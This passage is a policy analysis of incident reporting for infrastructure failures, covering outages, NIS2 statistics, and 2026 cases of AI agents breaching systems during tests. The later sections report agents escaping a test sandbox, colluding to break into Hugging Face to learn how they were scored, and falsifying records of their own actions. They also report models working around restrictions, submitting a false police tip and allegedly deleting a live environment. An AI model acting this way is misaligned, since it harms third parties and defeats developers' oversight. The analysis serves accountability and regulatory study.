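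ENISA also publishes combined statistics for many sectors. In these, system failures outnumbered malicious actions by a wide margin for years, until malicious actions suddenly moved ahead in 2025. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), a February post from CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, Otmar Lendl calls this change "wild" and criticises ENISA for publishing it without an explanation.

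Lendl compares the incident statistics to hospital statistics in which accidents had always been the main reason for emergency treatment, until one year half the cases were intentional violence. Anyone presenting those figures at a press conference would have to say whether violence had really increased or hospitals had changed what they reported.

There are good reasons to suspect a change in reporting. In Austrian data collected under the law before NIS2, voluntary reports concerned malicious incidents much more often than mandatory ones did. Suppose a country receives 100 mandatory reports a year, 70 about malfunctions and 30 about attacks. The next year it receives the same 100 plus 80 voluntary reports, 15 about malfunctions and 65 about attacks. Attacks now outnumber malfunctions 95 to 85, although the mandatory reports have not changed.

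The data also combine reports made under different laws. Lendl believes that the first eight years came entirely from telecom reporting, with other sectors joining in 2020. Countries then wrote NIS2 into national law at different times. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), only 18 of the 27 member states had notified the EU of full or partial national laws, and a common framework for incident reporting was still in progress. If some telecom outages went unreported during the change of rules, that alone would have lowered the recorded number of system failures, but no published figures show whether this happened.

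National guidance can also skew which causes companies report. In the examples from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, every integrity failure involves suspected malice, so a company that relied on those examples would report more attacks than malfunctions.

Attacks may have increased too. *More attacks, more reporting* (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, 2026) records 635 notifications in 2025, almost 70% more than the year before, and attributes the rise partly to stricter reporting rules and partly to growing pressure from attackers. It classes 556 of them as cyber-related, up 58%. The other notifications must therefore have risen faster, from roughly 25 to 79, as expected if new rules were bringing in more kinds of incident.

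The financial data are also evidence against a general surge in attacks, because only a tenth of major incidents in the same year were cybersecurity incidents. This comparison is suggestive at best, since banks are better defended than most companies. But DORA's figures come from mandatory reports of major incidents, so they avoid the distortion that Lendl found in voluntary reports.

Lendl wants ENISA to break down root causes by type of report, and to plot the number of reports by months since NIS2 took effect in each country. Lendl also worries that countries may report so differently that adding their totals is pointless. One mid-sized country reportedly files fewer reports than Austria, and a small country with very low thresholds could outweigh several larger ones in the total. Lendl concludes that the figures are not fit for decision-making.

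That criticism seems right for anyone using the 2025 reversal to decide how to split spending between attacks and malfunctions. It does less to weaken the narrower point that benign failures reach ENISA, since even a badly mixed dataset shows that they do.

ENISA could probably answer part of the criticism with data it already collects. According to ENISA, the manual for its NIS2 database instructs national authorities to mark each report as voluntary or mandatory and to give the incident's root cause. National forms can supply both facts. For example, the Dutch cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL, asks in its *Report an incident form* whether a notification is voluntary and whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

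### Relays that act when they should not

The North American grid has a better measure of one kind of malfunction, the protection system misoperations that owners must investigate under PRC-004. According to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), NERC divides the number of misoperations by the total number of times protection systems operated, and tracks this rate for each region.

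The misoperation rate in the western region was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to WECC, which oversees reliability there. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the last three months of 2025, based on 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for the region overseen by MRO, another reliability body, and projects a similar rate for 2025. Rates across the continent are stable or improving, according to RTO Insider's *NERC State of Reliability Report Highlights Progress and New Challenges* (2025), but NERC still considers misoperations a concern because they can make another event much worse.

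Incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in the western region in 2024, more than any other cause, followed by relay failures and malfunctions at 14%. Misoperations from incorrect settings rose by nearly 60% in a year, even though the overall misoperation rate fell. A relay with a wrong setting is fairly similar to a benign AI failure, because the device operates as set but produces the wrong result.

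Dividing misoperations by total operations makes these figures more useful than a simple count. If relays operate twice as often in a stormy year and misoperations double, the rate stays the same, so the increase isn't evidence that the relays have got worse. The European cyber figures have no such denominator, because companies don't report how many software updates went well. A grid operator could calculate a similar rate for an AI dispatch model by dividing the number of times staff override it by the number of recommendations it makes.

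### Joe Weiss's count of unlabelled incidents

Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer who runs a consultancy, has argued for years that a cyber incident does not need an attacker. His 2024 article in the trade magazine Control Global, *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity incident reporting is not working*, gives the example of the 1990 collapse of AT&T's long-distance network. A software upgrade had added a one-line bug to each of 114 switches, and callers lost service just as they would have if someone had planted the bug on purpose.

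Weiss counts more than 1,500 control-system cyber incidents in the electricity sector and more than 150 in the water sector, and says very few of them were identified as cyber-related. The electricity count draws at least partly on utilities' DOE-417 reports to the Department of Energy. These reports are not specifically about cyber incidents, so Weiss reads them and decides which ones qualify.

According to Weiss, utilities reported more than 200 incidents between 2018 and 2024 in which a grid control centre completely lost monitoring or control for at least 30 minutes. The department classed fewer than five as cyber-related. Weiss considers all of them obviously cyber-related, whether or not anyone intended them.

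That goes too far, since a control centre can also lose monitoring because of a cut communications line or a failed power supply. Still, some of the 200 were probably software failures that the department's labels do not identify. The utilities did report these incidents and the department has them on file, so "unrecorded" is not quite the right word, but anyone who searched that file for cyber incidents would find almost none. Weiss's complaint is stronger for incidents below the reporting threshold, which may leave no public record.

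The totals are hard to use as evidence. Weiss's article doesn't list the incidents or give a rule for which events count, so nobody can check whether another engineer would count 1,500 or 300. In Control Global's *OT cybersecurity* (2026), Weiss puts the number of control-system cyber incidents in 2025 alone at more than one million, again without giving a method. This figure covers all sectors, but it is hundreds of times larger than the two earlier totals combined. The definition must have become much wider, or each affected device may now count as an incident.

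The argument does not depend on the totals. Weiss wants engineers and security staff to share one definition, so that a sensor sending false readings gets the same attention whether it is broken or hacked. This would help in version D of the cold-spell example, where nobody yet knows the cause. But calling every electronic fault a cyber incident could make the few attacks hard to find among thousands of reports of worn-out sensors. A separate field for suspected malice, like the one on the Dutch form, would avoid most of that problem.

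### No category for AI

None of the published cause categories in these datasets mentions AI. DORA has five root causes (malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external event), and a failure caused by a bad model could plausibly fall under any of the last four. ENISA's telecom categories include software bugs and faulty updates but not wrong outputs from a working model, and DOE-417 has no option even for software faults. These figures therefore don't show how many of the 113 telecom system failures involved AI.

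A yes-or-no question about AI involvement would be easy to add. The common NIS2 templates are a natural place for it, because the European Commission plans to make them mandatory. Many companies would have to answer "unknown" at first, particularly where a supplier runs the software, but even those answers would show how often operators cannot tell whether AI was involved.

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, record AI involvement by design but rely mainly on news coverage. News outlets report when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but usually not when a grid model leaves the grid short of reserves on a cold night. A shortage of infrastructure cases in these databases would therefore be weak evidence that such failures are rare.

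## Automated failures with no attacker

Investigation reports on individual failures can show how an automated system fails when nobody attacked it and what happens afterwards, which incident statistics with no category for AI cannot. The best-documented cases mostly involve conventional software, but the operators had to work out whom to tell, just as operators of a failed AI system would.

### The alarm that failed silently in Ohio

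On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without anyone noticing. BTW Media puts the failure at about 14:14. The grid was still within its operating limits, and FirstEnergy did not lose its first major line until 15:05, when the line touched a tree. More lines failed over the next hour, and shortly after 16:00 the failures spread across eight US states and Ontario.

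The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). That is about 150 times the outage in version A of the cold-spell example. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

FirstEnergy's alarms had been down for 51 minutes when it first lost a line to a tree. As with the unnoticed drift in version C, a reporting duty would not have helped during that time, because the operators did not know that anything had failed.

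The US and Canadian governments set up the task force the next day. Its security working group found no sign that an attacker had caused the blackout. US utilities already had to send emergency reports to the Department of Energy, but NERC's reliability rules were voluntary. The task force made 46 recommendations. The first was to make reliability rules mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Congress passed a law allowing mandatory rules in 2005. A blackout that no attacker caused therefore led to the law that gives NERC's security standard its legal force, though that standard applies only to malicious or suspicious events.

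NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and instead blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since any software can fail and a control room needs a way to notice when it does. But it makes software failures harder to find later, because someone searching a list of causes might see only management failures.

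### One flight plan and 700,000 people

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the software that processes flight plans for most UK airspace. NATS, which runs air traffic control there, uses the software to find where each aircraft will enter and leave the UK and to send controllers the part of the route in between.

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software found the entry point and then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the original plan, DVL referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

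The software shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same flight plan, so it shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops |
| 10:43 | NATS tells Eurocontrol, which manages European air traffic flow, that it needs to restrict flights |
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour begins |
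| 12:32 | Stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | Limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing restarts |
| 18:03 | Last restrictions end |

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system processed about 800 in a busy hour. Restarting the software did not help, because another system kept sending it the same flight plan. The manufacturer found a solution within about 30 minutes of being called, but NATS had first spent four hours going through its own levels of engineering support. An operator whose AI model fails could lose time the same way if only the vendor understands the model.

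NATS (2023) estimated a week later that airlines had probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) estimated that more than 700,000 people were affected, and its review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Neither a safety incident nor an attack

NATS described the event in its final report as "not a safety incident", and the CAA's panel agreed that nobody had reported a safety occurrence as a direct result. NATS also ruled out a cyber cause. Even so, the reporting duty that fits best comes from the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which many people would consider a cybersecurity law. The Regulations implement the EU directive that NIS2 later replaced.

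The CAA tells operators on its *Urgent reporting* page that NIS incidents include "both cyber and non-cyber related disruption". The Department for Transport's *Implementation of the NIS Directive* (2018) sets the reporting threshold for en-route air traffic control at more than 10,000 minutes of unscheduled delay in 24 hours. The operator has 72 hours to notify the department. Automatic processing had become unavailable, so classifying the failure would not have depended on the meaning of "integrity".

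The failure delayed about 575 flights, so an average delay of 18 minutes would have been enough to pass the threshold. On a literal reading, the 1,500 cancelled flights would not count towards it, because a flight that never leaves has no delay to measure. An effect threshold can therefore miss a failure's worst effects if it measures the wrong kind of effect. The thresholds for airports and airlines count cancellations instead of delays.

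It isn't publicly clear whether NATS filed a NIS notice. The government knew about the failure anyway, since NATS's chief executive briefed the Transport Secretary that afternoon. The CAA received a preliminary report within a week and then commissioned the independent panel.

### The check that disappeared in an update

After the panel had finished its report, NATS found from tests in June 2024 that the original 2018 version of the software handled the same flight plan without stopping. That version had a check that detected that the result was nonsense and sent the plan to a person. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and NATS had not known that the check existed.

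This update is the closest parallel in the case to a retrained AI model. It worked for ordinary flights but removed protection against a rare kind, and nobody found out for two years. The CAA had not audited the update because it seemed unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. With conventional software, engineers could at least run the old version, find the missing check and explain the difference.

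NATS immediately added filters to block similar flight plans and installed a permanent fix on the night of 18 September. The panel made 34 recommendations, including reviews of how NATS assures its software and when it uses different software for backups. The CAA also committed to making sure the system could keep running after errors that nobody had specified in advance.

NATS defended the shutdown as the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one flight plan was bad or many were. The panel thought the design should have isolated the bad plan. Both positions depend on the software being able to detect a nonsensical result. An AI model without such a check might have sent controllers a plausible but wrong route and kept running. That could have been more dangerous than the shutdown, even though it would have caused no queues at airports.

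### When a bad file reaches every computer

Unlike the UK failure, which involved one company's system, the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 affected organisations around the world. The security company sent its customers a faulty file, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to systems.

The CrowdStrike file told the company's software which suspicious behaviour to look for. It referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many computers by hand. CrowdStrike investigated the failure itself and published the root cause. It now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

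Organizations disrupted by the same file had different reporting duties. A US bank that suffered a material disruption probably had to tell its regulator within 36 hours, because the banking rule covers failures of any cause. CIRCIA was not in force, but even if it had been, a hospital would not have had to tell CISA, because CrowdStrike had its customers' permission to update their computers.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 came closer to being an AI failure. The company carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file listing the features the model uses. The file grew beyond a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. Many websites showed errors for about three hours.

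According to Cloudflare's account, published the same day, some customers were still using an older version of its software. That version kept running but wrongly gave every visitor a score of zero. A low score normally marks a likely bot, so websites with rules to block low scores blocked real people.

One bad file caused both a crash and a wrong output. The crash, which was the part that made the news, was plainly a loss of availability under a law like NIS2. It is harder to say whether the scores of zero compromised integrity, since the software was working but gave a wrong answer. The blocked visitors lost access either way.

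This was a failure of the system around an AI model, not an error in the model's output. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a large attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. They then traced the errors to the file, stopped its distribution and restored an earlier version. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside, and to add more ways to switch features off quickly. As with NATS, it is not publicly known whether the company notified a regulator.

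### Did an AI agent cause Amazon's outage?

The clearest reported case of an AI system's own action disrupting a major infrastructure company is small and disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page summarises the allegation that Amazon engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated part of the working environment.

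The Financial Times broke the story in early 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon had written an internal report on the cause but never published it.

Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, which it classed as user error, not AI error. It called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action (CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The interruption affected a single service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also called a claim in the newspaper about a second event "entirely false".

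These accounts are largely compatible. Kiro may have chosen a drastic fix, and badly set permissions may have allowed it to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. That makes the permissions a cause, but an engineer might not have made the same choice. The company's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense on either account because a second person could stop a bad decision by a human or an agent.

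NERC also blamed people instead of software after the 2003 blackout, but it published a long report that outsiders could check. The internal report in this case would probably settle most of the dispute. Without it, the case is fair evidence that an AI agent was involved in an outage, but weak evidence about how much its judgement contributed.

Infrastructure rules probably did not require a report. Cost Explorer helps customers understand their bills, and losing it does not stop their computers from running. The agent also appears to have used access that Amazon had given it, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule on unauthorised acts would fit poorly too. Amazon says it reviews incidents internally whether or not they affect customers, but those reviews are not public, and the public learned about this incident because employees talked to a newspaper.

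### The Oldsmar water plant

In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move on a control screen. The setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back immediately, and nobody was hurt. The city called the county sheriff, who announced an intrusion three days later. The FBI and the Secret Service investigated, and federal agencies issued a public warning that attackers had gained access to the plant.

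Two years later, the city's former manager called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. These statements cast doubt on the confident 2021 account of an intrusion, though they don't prove it was an accident. People had meanwhile cited that account as a reason for stronger cybersecurity at water plants.

Reporting quickly was still the right decision, because the operator could not have known the cause. The mistake was to treat the first explanation as settled. Some remedies work whatever the cause. A fixed upper limit on the chemical setting would stop an intruder, a careless employee or a faulty AI controller from raising it a hundredfold.

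### The US outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit US air traffic control, Microsoft 365, banks and the National Security Agency, among others. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) reports that the nationwide halt to flights on 13 November was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported disruption at 17 air traffic centres and 12,462 cancelled flights. That is about eight times as many cancellations as on the day of the UK failure.

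ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that officials denied an attack had caused the outages, though many people suspected one. The White House blamed separate problems with patches and upgrades. Two senators, one from each party, said the pattern needed more explanation.

The officials are probably right that no attack caused the November outages. Large systems fail often enough that several can fail in the same week by chance, and people notice outages more once they start looking for a pattern. But finding no evidence of an attack is a weaker reason to rule one out than knowing exactly what went wrong. NATS could rule out an attack within a week because it had traced its failure to two places with the same location code. A similar public explanation for each November outage would be more convincing than further denials.

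Microsoft's preliminary review put its disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). CIRCIA did not yet require Microsoft to report the disruption to CISA, but under NIS2 a cloud provider would have to report an outage that long if it affected enough European users.

AI may have played an indirect part. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that organisations were racing to patch security flaws that AI had found, and that the patches could cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. No AI system malfunctioned in that chain of events, so an operator could truthfully answer "no" to a reporting form's question about whether an AI system had failed.

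### The failures that nobody writes up

There is little public evidence of AI models themselves failing in the operation of power grids, pipelines, railways or water systems. Of the cases above, only the Amazon outage may have started with an AI system's decision, and it affected a billing tool.

Such failures may really be rare, because operators have used AI mainly to forecast and advise, and a person or a conventional safety system can often catch a mistake. Many operators have also been cautious about letting AI control equipment. If this explains the rarity, the number of failures should rise as AI agents take on more of the work.

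Underreporting is almost certainly part of the explanation too. Governments investigated the 2003 blackout because 50 million people lost power, and the CAA commissioned its review after hundreds of thousands of people faced travel disruption. A model that wastes fuel for a month, or a bad recommendation that an operator rejects, would attract neither an inquiry nor press coverage.

Conventional outages also go unreported. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that companies had not reported several recent digital infrastructure outages because they fell below its reporting thresholds. It believed the outages could have had a significant impact on essential services, and it lowered the thresholds, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Ofcom lowers thresholds for reporting Network and Information Systems incidents*. If regulators miss outages, they are likely to miss wrong outputs from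 automated systems that cause no outage.

The way a system fails also affects whether anyone investigates. The NATS and CrowdStrike failures stopped computers at a definite moment, so engineers knew when to start looking and could test their explanation by reproducing the crash. A drifting model has no definite moment of failure, so published cases are skewed towards failures that are sudden and easy to explain. An operator who prepared only for these would be poorly prepared for drift.

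Even a thorough incident report cannot establish a failure rate. NATS's software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before the one that stopped it. That count is useful, but it is little help in predicting the next failure from a rare combination of conditions. For AI models in infrastructure, the public record usually does not even show how many times the model worked.

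## AI agents that break into systems without a human attacker

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. Each break-in was a security breach for the organisation whose computers were entered, and the developer's own system had caused it by misbehaving. It was also a benign AI failure, because no person intended the harm. Rules that separate malfunctions from attacks don't handle such cases well.

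### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning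 that the attack was outside their task.

METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which is good evidence for the broad outline of the attack. The details are less certain because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and could not rule out that the model's account was misleading.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were focused more on the scoring than on the answers. A breached company can describe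 what an agent did to its systems, but it usually needs the developer's records to find out why.

### Anthropic's incidents and a false police tip

Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests between April and July 2026, because the test environments were misconfigured. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes this as a malfunction that directly caused unauthorised access. The description is AI-generated and not an official OECD view, but it shows how easily one event can be classed as both a malfunction and unauthorised access.

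On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

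One of these incidents did not involve a break-in. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved cases while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to find out (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. The tip was marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted any officers, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

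Anyone can use a public tip form, so using one is hard to call unauthorised access, and the police website worked normally. A power company could face a similar problem if an agent sent false reports of fallen lines through its public outage page during a storm. Repair crews would go to the wrong streets, but the company would see neither an intrusion nor a malfunction and would probably assume that a customer had made a mistake. It would have no reason to report anything until the agent's developer noticed.

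### Three state laws with the same definition

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents themselves. They are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and they apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

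- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

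A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

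New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition but have shorter deadlines.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
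| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

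All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

An amendment to California's SB 53 narrowed its definition of a critical safety incident by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's governor later credited SB 53 as the basis for the RAISE Act, according to CalMatters (2025).

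### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the shared definition to the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time.

The first three categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and there is no sign that the break-in hurt anyone. That leaves the deception category, which has three conditions.

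The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this may be met, since the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

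METR's report, published a month later, makes it more likely that the agents engaged in deception. At least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified passages. In the cases METR saw, however, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A developer uses test scores to learn what its model can do, so fooling the scorer could count as subverting "monitoring". But "monitoring" could also mean only systems that watch for misbehaviour. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count under either reading, because the deception must be against the developer.

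The second condition is that the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills on a set task and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. They consider this condition arguably met.

They think the third condition, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Greater hacking ability raises the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. But the law lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control as dangerous conduct. METR also found that the agents achieved things together that they probably could not have achieved alone. A company could reasonably decide either way, and if a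 report would embarrass it, it has a reason to decide that the condition wasn't met.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to know too much before it reports. Finding out whether a model was deceptive may take a long investigation, the kind that reports are supposed to prompt. The dates support this objection, because if the 15 days began on 21 July, they ended on 5 August, three weeks before METR published its findings. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on whether an event would change outsiders' understanding of the risks, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a safety failure. For some events, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later.

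A report under SB 53 might not have revealed much. The state's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public could not use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Xinhua reports that the suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its actions could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

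This approach avoids most of the difficulties with the reporting law because the state's case is about what OpenAI knew, did and told the public. The state doesn't have to show that the agents deceived the company or that anyone was hurt. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

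The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to Xinhua, a count based on what the company told investigators. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. They may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the allegations are roughly right, an investigation uncovered about 50 incidents that the public had not heard of.

Lawsuits are slow, however, and California filed this one four months after the break-in, far too late to warn another target. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to write less down. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations, so the cost to OpenAI will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

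### If the target had been a power company

Suppose the agents had instead broken into a grid operator's dispatch system to look for data and had accidentally taken it offline. As in version A of the cold-spell example, 400 MW of load loses power for 20 minutes.

The operator's reporting duties would be much clearer than in version A, where its own model made a mistake. The operator would see an intruder in a system that the grid depends on, so it would have to file a one-hour security report under CIP-008 as well as the outage report to the Department of Energy. In Europe, NIS2 would apply without any dispute over what "integrity" means, because an intruder had taken the system offline. NERC's standards don't cover US water companies, so their reporting duties would depend more on CIRCIA once its reporting requirement takes effect.

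Five days later, an AI developer announces that the agents were its own and that no one meant them to break in. Under NERC's guide, the announcement probably would not make the event benign like the backhoe crash, because the agents got past the operator's cybersecurity controls. Under CIRCIA, the classification depends on whether the agents acted "without lawful authority".

### Can an agent act without lawful authority?

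The best argument that AI agents can gain unauthorized access without a human attacker is that authority means permission, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The grid operator never gave the agents permission, and the developer had no right to give it on the operator's behalf. A bad forecast by the operator's own model is different because that model stays within the access it has. SB 53 also treats a cyberattack as something a model can do by itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers murder, assault, extortion and theft on the condition that the conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but it sets no such condition for cyberattacks.

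The best argument against saying that an AI agent acted without lawful authority is that only people and organisations can have or lack such authority. On this view, software that escapes from a test is more like a lorry that rolls into a substation after its brakes fail. The lorry has no permission to be there, but nobody would say it acted unlawfully. CISA's proposal supports this reading when it refers to incidents that someone "perpetrated", and computer crime laws generally require that a person intended to gain access.

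The first argument is stronger for a reporting rule, because CIRCIA's definition covers an "occurrence" that jeopardises a system without lawful authority and does not require a crime or a guilty person. The lorry comparison also fails, because a lorry does not look for a way in or try another when the first one doesn't work. Other possible targets need a warning from CISA whether or not a person directs the agents. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question.

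### Can an agent be malicious?

It is harder to decide whether these intrusions are malicious, because malice describes a state of mind. In law it often means deliberately doing something wrongful without an excuse, and does not require spite. METR found that agents joined the attack although they realised that it was out of scope and unethical. Anthropic reran one of its own incidents, editing the record to give the model stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. If an employee did that, many people would call it malicious, or at least reckless. In a complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "engage in malicious and unauthorized behavior".

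The agents do not seem to have intended to harm Hugging Face. They were trying to get a passing score, and the damage was a side effect. Anthropic reports that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it acted. When a model writes that something is wrong, the sentence might reflect patterns in its training data without anything like a person's understanding.

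The evidence does not settle which view is right, and an operator with an hour to report cannot settle it either. If a rule covered only malicious acts, the operator would have to decide whether an AI agent can have malicious intent before knowing whether to report. NERC's definition mostly avoids this problem because it also covers "suspicious" events, which an operator can judge from its own logs.

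### The target's duty and the developer's duty

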